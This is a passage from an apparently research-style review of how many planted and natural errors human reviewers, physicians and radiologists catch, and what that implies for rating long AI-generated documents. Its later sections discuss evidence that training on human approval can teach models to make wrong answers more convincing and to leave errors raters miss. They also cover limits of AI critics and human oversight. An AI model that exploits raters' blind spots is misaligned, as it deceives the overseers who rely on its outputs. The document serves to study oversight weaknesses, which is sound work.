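Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and they are a worse problem because adding more readers of the same kind won't solve it. If the document also contains ten contradictions that neither Anna nor Ben would ever notice, the estimate is still 20, but 14 errors remain instead of four.

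Assigned perspectives can cause the opposite mistake. If Anna reads as a tester and Ben as a user, they may share only two errors. The formula then gives a total of 60, of which they have found 20. But the overlap may be low just because they were looking for different things, and only a handful of errors may be left. Giving readers different roles can help them find more errors, but it can also make it harder to estimate how many they missed.

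One possible remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately. This works well for the 50 misspellings in the earlier example. Each reader finds about 45, and about 40 are found by both, so the estimate is close to 50. Each reader also finds about five of the contradictions, but there is a 60% chance that none are found by both. If that happens, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no estimate.

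## How many planted errors experts catch in whole documents

An experimenter who plants the errors knows how many there are and doesn't have to estimate the number from overlapping lists. Medical journals have used planted errors to test peer reviewers, the outside experts who read a research paper and advise the editor whether to publish it. Peer review resembles checking a long report because reviewers usually read the whole document alone and at their own pace, and the errors that matter most are flaws in method and reasoning.

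### Peer reviewers

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers, or asking some to sign their reports, made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

Baxt and colleagues published a similar test the same year. They invented a trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Roughly 200 responded. Those who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions found 30%, and the few who would have accepted it found 17%. About two-thirds of the reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

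Schroter and colleagues (2008) asked 607 reviewers to take part in a study using three published trial reports, which they had altered and stripped of the authors' names (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*). The changes included nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper (*Keep calm and carry on*). On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

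Some reviewers did much better than others. Where the average was lowest, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.4. An editor who picks one reviewer may therefore get someone who finds five of the nine errors or someone who finds none.

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training reviewers with a workshop or a self-study package would help, and found that it had little effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training, mentoring or feedback with 616 reviewers and found no improvement in the quality of their reports. The trials varied and the margin of error was fairly wide, so a modest benefit is possible. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* also concludes that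 such schemes have had little impact, and suggests that they may come too late in a researcher's career.

Rushing probably doesn't explain these low rates. In the BMJ's training trial, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109. Even for a paper of 8,800 words, that is about 80 words a minute, although the time may include writing the review. Schotter's proofreaders read more than 220 words a minute when they looked for wrong words.

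However, reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report. They may have left an error out because they thought it minor, or because they had already found enough to reject the paper. The second explanation doesn't easily fit Baxt's results, since the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most errors.

Two studies of real papers suggest that detection rates are also low when errors aren't planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites one in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 82 papers, averaging 8,820 words, from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had made.

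Under Pólya's formula, the 25.8% overlap would estimate the second reviewer's hit rate if every point were a real error and the reviewers worked independently, and it is close to Schroter's 29%. But many points in a review are suggestions or matters of judgment, and editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, so the overlap would be low even if each reviewer caught every error in their own field.

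### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Experts can miss as much in a short text. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts were faulty. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so another four to eight edited it without adequately correcting the error. Some may have noticed the error and corrected it badly, while others may have changed only the tone or wording. The fact that someone has edited a draft is therefore weak evidence that they have checked its claims.

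The experiment had only four faulty drafts, so one unusually subtle error would have a large effect on the average. Two-thirds therefore isn't a general miss rate for AI-generated messages. In addition, the physicians' main task was to answer patients, which may have left less attention for checking.

### Whether experts notice what is missing

Some of the errors in the AI-drafted replies were omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Omissions ought to be harder to notice, but the experiment used too few drafts to detect a moderate difference.

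Omissions are also hard to plant. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, tried to remove all trace of particular facts from clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by AI models. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An experimenter who deletes one sentence may therefore record a miss when the reader rightly didn't object because the same information was on another page. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice that a fact is missing from its proper place when it still appears elsewhere.

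#### Comparing a summary with its source

Readers who have the source document can look for omissions more directly, by comparing it with the summary. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians did this with AI-generated summaries of medical conversations and hospital records, highlighting every source sentence that they thought was important but missing from the summary. In 38 reviews without software assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and spent 11.4 minutes on each document.

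The three varied widely around that average, finding 70%, 63% and 20% of the errors. All three co-wrote the study, so they probably understood the task better than most clinicians would.

The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, but they highlighted many sentences to do so, and only 15.2% of those counted as omissions. They highlighted an average of 33 sentences per review, out of about 90 in the source if the documents were typical of the collections they came from. Highlighting 33 of 90 sentences at random would find about 37% of the omissions. The comparison is rough because the clinicians may have highlighted more in longer documents.

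Some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable objections, because clinicians don't always agree about what a summary should contain. These omissions weren't planted, so an AI model, GPT-5, labelled which source sentences were important and missing, using a human-written summary as a guide. Bedi and colleagues checked 46 documents and found that the model's labels agreed with those of two clinicians nearly as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

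*OmitEHR* (2026) shows how much experts can disagree about errors even when they don't have to find them. Software listed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-generated hospital summaries, and two clinicians independently judged them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.84, about half as many. A reader who marks the same sentences can therefore have a different hit rate depending on whether researchers count the omissions that either clinician confirmed or only those that both did.

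In another 37 of Bedi's reviews, software highlighted possible omissions for the clinicians. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the 50.4% highlighted without the software. Counting the omissions that only the software highlighted brings the total to 79.0%.

#### Missing words and findings in radiology reports

Some omissions create a contradiction within the document. In emergency radiology reports, one section describes what the images show and another gives the radiologist's conclusion. If the description mentions inflamed sinuses but the conclusion calls the study normal, a reader can see from the report alone that the conclusion omits a finding.

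Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested 12 radiologists on 100 reports in Chinese. Half the reports contained one or two planted errors, 64 in total. Twelve were omissions, and the rest included misspellings, wrong units and confusion between left and right. Individual radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with an average of 61.8%. (The abstract gives 25% for one resident, but the detailed results give 42%.) They found 66% of the other errors, so these omissions were only slightly harder to find.

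Experience made a much larger difference. Senior radiologists found 81% of all errors, attending radiologists (the middle group) found 68%, and residents, who were still in training, found 45%. The residents didn't raise noticeably more false alarms. Everyone read the same reports, so easier material can't explain the gap, but there were only four people at each level.

Six of the radiologists worked under conditions meant to match a test in which the software was first given six example reports. They found 70% of the errors, while the other six radiologists found 59%. Seeing examples may have helped, but the two groups were different people, so the first six may simply have been better checkers.

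### Other results from short medical reports

The share of errors that readers catch varies widely even among short radiology reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds a report. In a study of head scans that Shen and colleagues cite, readers caught between 33% and 69% of factual errors.

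In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked reports with different numbers of planted errors. They recorded an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they recorded only three errors in total. The radiologists seem to have found most of the planted errors with few false alarms, but these averages don't show whether each error they recorded was a planted one. The categories are also too broad to show whether finding some errors made the radiologists more likely to miss others.

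Fox and colleagues tested two physicians on MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes for testing error detection, and report that they correctly judged whether a note contained an error 81% and 69% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with hit rates, because they also count the error-free notes that the physicians correctly passed.

Suppose half the notes contain an error. A physician who is right about 69% of all notes may have caught 69% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 31% of the sound ones. A physician who caught only 38% of the faulty notes and never flagged a sound one would have the same accuracy. An employer who wants to know how many errors will reach patients therefore needs the hit rate, which is the share of faulty notes caught.

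### Errors that survive peer review

If peer reviewers miss most major flaws, published papers should still contain errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in 2,500 papers on AI from two major conferences and a journal, using a checker based on GPT-5. The checker was restricted to objective mistakes, such as faulty calculations, invalid proofs and contradictions between a table and the text. It flagged at least one possible mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper.

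The researchers then checked 316 of these flags themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes could change a result or mislead a typical reader. One paper described a model trained on half of a set of 30 million pairs of phrases, but the set contained only about 300,000.

To measure how much the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in 15 altered copies of five papers. It found 60.0% of them. Of the 4.66 mistakes it reported per paper on average, 83.2%, or about 3.9, were real. If those are 60% of the total, an average paper contains about 6.5 objective mistakes.

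This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers measured precision only on papers where the checker had flagged something potentially serious, and its flags may be less reliable elsewhere. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The people who confirmed the flags could see the checker's explanation, which may have persuaded them to accept some doubtful ones.

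The result shows that many objective mistakes remain after expert review, but it doesn't give the reviewers' miss rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes they caught before publication. Authors may also have introduced new mistakes while revising, and reviewers may have noticed some small ones, such as a reference to the wrong equation, but not thought them worth reporting.

### What could explain the spread

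These studies give average hit rates from under 30% to nearly 90%. The table compares five of them, using per-error rates only.

| Study | Document | Time for each | Task | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Full report of a medical trial | About two hours | Review it for a journal | 29–33% of major errors |
| Biro and colleagues | Short reply to a patient | Not reported | Answer the patient | About a third |
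| Bedi and colleagues | Summary and its source | 11 minutes | Find omissions | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | Short radiology report | About two to three minutes | Find errors | 65% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Short radiology report | 25 seconds or more | Find errors | 80–89% |

The longest documents had one of the lowest hit rates, but they also had some of the hardest errors. A reviewer looking for a flaw in how a trial assigned its patients has to know how such trials should work and think about what the researchers did, while a radiologist can find "left" where another section says "right" just by comparing two short passages. The kind of error can make a large difference even when the length stays the same. For example, Shafto's proofreaders corrected 76% of spelling errors and 39% of meaning errors in the same short passages.

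Length also can't explain why the physicians missed so many errors in short replies to patients. Their task may be part of the reason, since the radiologists, unlike the physicians, knew they were looking for errors. But knowing this isn't enough for a high hit rate. The developers in the NASA inspection experiment knew it too, and with their usual method they found at most a quarter of the defects in documents of 16 or 17 pages.

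Access to sources may also matter. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians who checked replies to patients had no source document. Bedi's clinicians had one and found a larger share of the errors, but they were also looking specifically for omissions and highlighted about a third of the source, so the comparison can't show how much having the source helped. Peer reviewers can usually consult other research, but they can't tell from the paper alone whether the authors copied a number correctly from their own records.

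There is better evidence that experience affects how many errors readers catch, because Shen's senior radiologists and residents read identical reports. But experience can't explain the low rates in peer review, where the reviewers were also experts. Time seems to matter less than experience or the kind of error, since peer reviewers spent the longest and were among those who found the fewest errors.

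None of these studies isolates the effect of length. Researchers could do so by planting the same flaws in the methods section of a trial report, then giving some reviewers only that section and others the full paper. Both groups would need the same instructions and as much time as they wanted. If reviewers found more of the flaws in the section alone, the rest of the paper must have made them harder to find. If both groups found about three in ten, the flaws themselves would be hard to find, and dividing a long document into shorter parts would help little.

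## What the findings predict for raters of long AI-generated documents

Developers often ask raters of AI-generated documents for one score, or for a preference between two documents. The raters may have no sources to check against and very little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that much of the feedback used to train and compare AI models comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each judgment.

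Schotter's proofreaders read 226 words a minute when they looked for wrong words. At that speed, a fifty-page report, which has about 25,000 words, takes nearly two hours to read once. A rater with ten minutes could read less than a tenth of it and would have to skim or skip the rest. Lapses of attention and failures of memory would cause further misses.

An error that a rater notices may still not affect the score, because the rater has to decide how much it matters. One rater may deduct a point for a wrong date that another considers trivial.

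### More text than people can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI said it found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts instead.

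The BMJ's reviewers spent about two hours on a paper. At that rate, one person would need 36 working weeks to read all 722 manuscripts, and checking a new proof usually takes longer than reviewing a medical trial. About 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check, which leaves the rest to human readers. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one mathematician describes even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages, as overwhelming.

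In a study of code review, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of proposed code changes to AI. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

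The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer grew by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

This is direct evidence that people examined a smaller share of the work, but it doesn't show that they let more errors through. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes didn't increase. He et al. point out that these measures can miss defects, especially those that take a long time to cause trouble.

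### How AI-generated text changes the causes of misses

AI-generated reports usually contain few misspellings, so most of their errors are of kinds that readers miss more often. Language models also tend to choose words that are likely in context. When a model gets a name wrong, the wrong name is therefore more likely to fit the context, like "Moses" in a question about Noah's ark, than to stand out, like "Nixon", and readers are more likely to miss it.

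Fluent prose may make such errors easier to accept. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025), a 14-week study of a student newsroom, found that people making short news videos often accepted coherent but flawed AI suggestions. The study had only five student creators and no comparison with human-written suggestions. But AI text isn't always fluent. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of the 722 manuscripts so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A rater might likewise give a correct proof a low score because it is hard to understand.

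Omissions are especially hard to catch when raters have no sources. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that a lawyer can find a precedent missing from an AI-drafted document only by redoing the research. The claim is too strong for experts, who may already know the precedent, but it fits raters with no special knowledge of the subject.

The table lists the main predictions. "Supported by analogy" means the evidence comes from other kinds of text or from non-reading tasks, and "untested" means no experiment described here tests the prediction.

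| Prediction | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters approve many wrong answers | Directly tested, but with short answers | Wen and colleagues |
| Experts let errors in AI-written text pass | Directly tested, but with short texts | Physicians checking drafted replies |
| Raters accept false statements that suit the topic, even when they know the facts | Supported by analogy | Moses questions |
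| Raters overlook contradictions even when they remember the earlier statement | Supported by analogy | Short stories |
| Raters miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare | Supported by analogy | Typing errors and searches of images |
| Raters grow more reluctant to mark errors during a session | Supported by analogy | Laboratory monitoring and breast screening |
| Raters become less able to recognise false statements late in a long report | Untested | Shorter reading tasks give mixed results |
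| Contradictions become harder to notice as the passages get further apart | Untested | Stories with gaps of about 69 words |
| Correct spelling makes false statements harder to notice | Untested | Theories of reading disagree |

Poor detection of contradictions between distant pages will have little effect on the ratings if AI-generated reports seldom contain them, but how often they do is a separate question.

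### Comparing two reports with different numbers of errors

Suppose one report has two meaning-level errors and another has six. A rater has a 0.39 chance of catching each error, independently of the others. This is the share of meaning errors that Shafto's proofreaders found and corrected. The chance of finding exactly *k* of *n* errors is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.39^*k* × 0.61^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from *n*. Combining the results for the two reports gives the first row of the table. The second row repeats the calculation with a lower hit rate.

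| Chance of catching each error | More found in the worse report | Equal numbers found | More found in the better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 51% | 38% | 11% |

A rater who chooses at random when the numbers are equal picks the better report 86% of the time at the higher hit rate and 70% at the lower one. So even a rater who misses most errors provides some information, and many such ratings could identify the better report reliably. But a rater who has found no difference in accuracy may decide by style instead. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long-winded. If the worse report is the more confident one, raters who find no difference in accuracy will tend to choose it.

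The hit rate of 0.39 may not hold for a long report. Shafto's participants had ample time and knew that the passages contained many errors, so a rater would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, although an expert on the subject might catch more.

The assumption that the rater catches each error independently is also doubtful. Suppose the rater reads each report either carefully, catching 78% of its errors, or carelessly, catching none. If the two are equally likely, the rater still catches 39% of errors on average, but now finds more errors in the better report 24% of the time instead of 6%. Errors can also depend on one another. In the three withdrawn manuscripts, someone who missed the sign error would probably have accepted what followed from it.

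The calculation also ignores false alarms. If each report has 500 correct sentences and the rater wrongly objects to 1% of them, each report will get about five unjustified marks. With a hit rate of 0.39, the worse report then gets more marks in total only a little over 60% of the time, and the better one gets more over a quarter of the time.

### What training on the ratings rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use ratings to train a reward model that predicts which outputs people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. An error lowers a rating only if the rater notices it, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to avoid errors that raters miss.

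Suppose an AI's reports contain ten obvious errors, each of which raters catch 80% of the time, and ten subtle ones, each of which they catch 20% of the time. If training removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them, two obvious errors and eight subtle ones remain. The reports now contain ten errors instead of 20, but raters catch only 32% of them, compared with 50% before, although they are reading just as carefully. A developer who keeps testing raters with the same planted errors won't notice this drop.

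Missed errors can even raise a rating, for example when a rater believes an invented statistic and finds the argument more convincing because of it. False alarms lower ratings, because raters penalise true statements that look wrong. Real training may do better than these rating errors suggest if a model that learns to avoid obvious errors also becomes more careful in general.

#### An early test and its problems

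Wen and colleagues tested whether training an AI on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. In one task, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions saw an AI's answer to a question about a passage, with an argument for that answer. They had three minutes to choose between two possible answers and could consult the passage. The passages averaged very roughly 3,750 words (about 5,000 tokens), so reading a whole one in three minutes would have required reading about 1,250 words a minute. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

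The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs from the model before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted general preferences between AI answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs hardly any more accurate. People didn't put less effort into checking them afterwards, since they used the full three minutes for questions and slightly more time than before on programs. Some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often.

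The experiment may greatly exaggerate the effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models for this task hadn't seen the passages. The language model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

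Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward increased. It had fallen in their reproduction of the original training, so the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

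They didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so it's unknown whether people would spot more of the repaired model's wrong answers. They also don't dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original human results still show that hurried people can approve many more wrong answers from one model than from another of similar accuracy. But those results are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, and they don't cover long documents.

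#### When AI does the research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the same reasoning to plans for AI to do much of the research on keeping later AI systems safe. This research involves judgments with no clear test of success, such as how far a result from one experiment applies to a more capable system. If people judge such work poorly and training rewards their approval, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers seldom catch.

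They add that AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't make and so may not look for. For example, an AI might store a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the system being tested. Several AI-written papers may also share a mistaken assumption, so ten papers that agree could provide much less evidence than a reviewer thinks.

The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't test it on reviewers, and they acknowledge that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch. The argument also doesn't imply that AI-written research will contain more errors than human research. In the example of obvious and subtle errors, the total number of errors fell, although the remaining ones became harder to find. The argument is strongest where human approval is the only reward, and weaker for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, because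 training can then reward correctness directly.

### Breaks, searches, AI critics and shorter parts

Raters can work under better conditions than these examples assume, but each remedy addresses only some causes of misses. A break could help a rater whose mind has begun to wander. It would do little for one who never had time to read the report. Ahr's proofreaders and Tabach's judges of short texts also showed no clear decline for a break to reverse.

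Searching should help most with contradictions. A rater could list the figures in the summary and look for each one in the rest of the report. Checking thirty figures at a minute each would take half an hour, though this method can't reveal a wrong figure that is repeated throughout the report.

An AI critic, a system that points out possible errors, can read the whole document. The one that Bianchi and colleagues tested found 60% of the mistakes planted in research papers. A rater who catches 39% of errors alone and accepts all of such a critic's correct objections would end up catching 76% if the rater's misses were unrelated to the critic's, but only 60% if the rater caught nothing that the critic missed. An AI critic may well share blind spots with an AI writer, because AI systems often have similar training and data, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

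People may also fail to act on everything a critic flags. Bedi's clinicians left some omissions unmarked even though software had highlighted them. A developer could therefore gain more by checking the critic's objections separately than by showing them to a rater and collecting one score. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, so a critic that does well on ordinary mistakes may be less useful for the errors that remain after training.

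Dividing a report among several raters would give each part more time, but raters can miss contradictions between parts. If two conflicting statements appear at random places in a report divided into five equal parts, they have an 80% chance of falling in different parts. Someone would still have to compare the parts, perhaps with a shared list of figures and definitions. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about dividing research into smaller questions, which may still require difficult judgments and whose answers may be hard to combine. Having several people each read the whole report avoids the need to compare parts, but it takes more time in total, and they may still miss the same errors.

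### An experiment to separate length, position and time

To find out whether length itself causes misses, researchers could plant four errors of meaning in a four-page section that makes sense anywhere in a report, then count how many each rater finds. Half the raters would get the section in an eight-page report and half in a forty-page one. In each report, the section would come first for half the raters and last for the rest, and a program would show every page for either one minute or three. Raters would know the length of their report in advance.

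These choices produce eight groups. Both reports would need the same error rate on their other pages, because otherwise errors would also be rarer in the longer one. If raters did worse on the opening section of the forty-page report than on the opening section of the eight-page report, fatigue couldn't be the cause, because both groups would have read the same amount. Knowing how much was left might have discouraged them. If they did worse only when the section came at the end of the longer report, time on task would be a more likely explanation.

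Fixed page times prevent raters from hurrying, so two further pairs of groups would be useful. In one pair, raters would choose their own pace. In the other, they would have forty minutes whatever the length, which allows five minutes a page for the short report but only one for the long one. If a difference appeared only in the forty-minute pair, it would mean that the deadline, rather than length itself, was causing the misses.

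An experiment with about 230 raters across the eight main groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall fall in the hit rate from 39% to 29%, assuming that each rater's results on different errors correlate at 0.1. Testing whether the effect of length depends on position would take more raters. The researchers should use several sets of errors so that one unusually subtle error can't determine the result.

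Some raters should mark the errors in a document and others should only score it, with error-free versions for comparison. If raters mark the errors but give both versions the same score, better detection alone won't improve the ratings.

Planted errors also have to resemble the errors that remain after training. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an AI to hide errors in research papers while another team looks for them with AI assistance. Researchers could test the effect of training more directly by collecting errors the same AI made unprompted before and after it learned from ratings, then mixing them in the same reports. If raters caught fewer of the later errors, that would support the claim that training on ratings makes the remaining errors harder to find.
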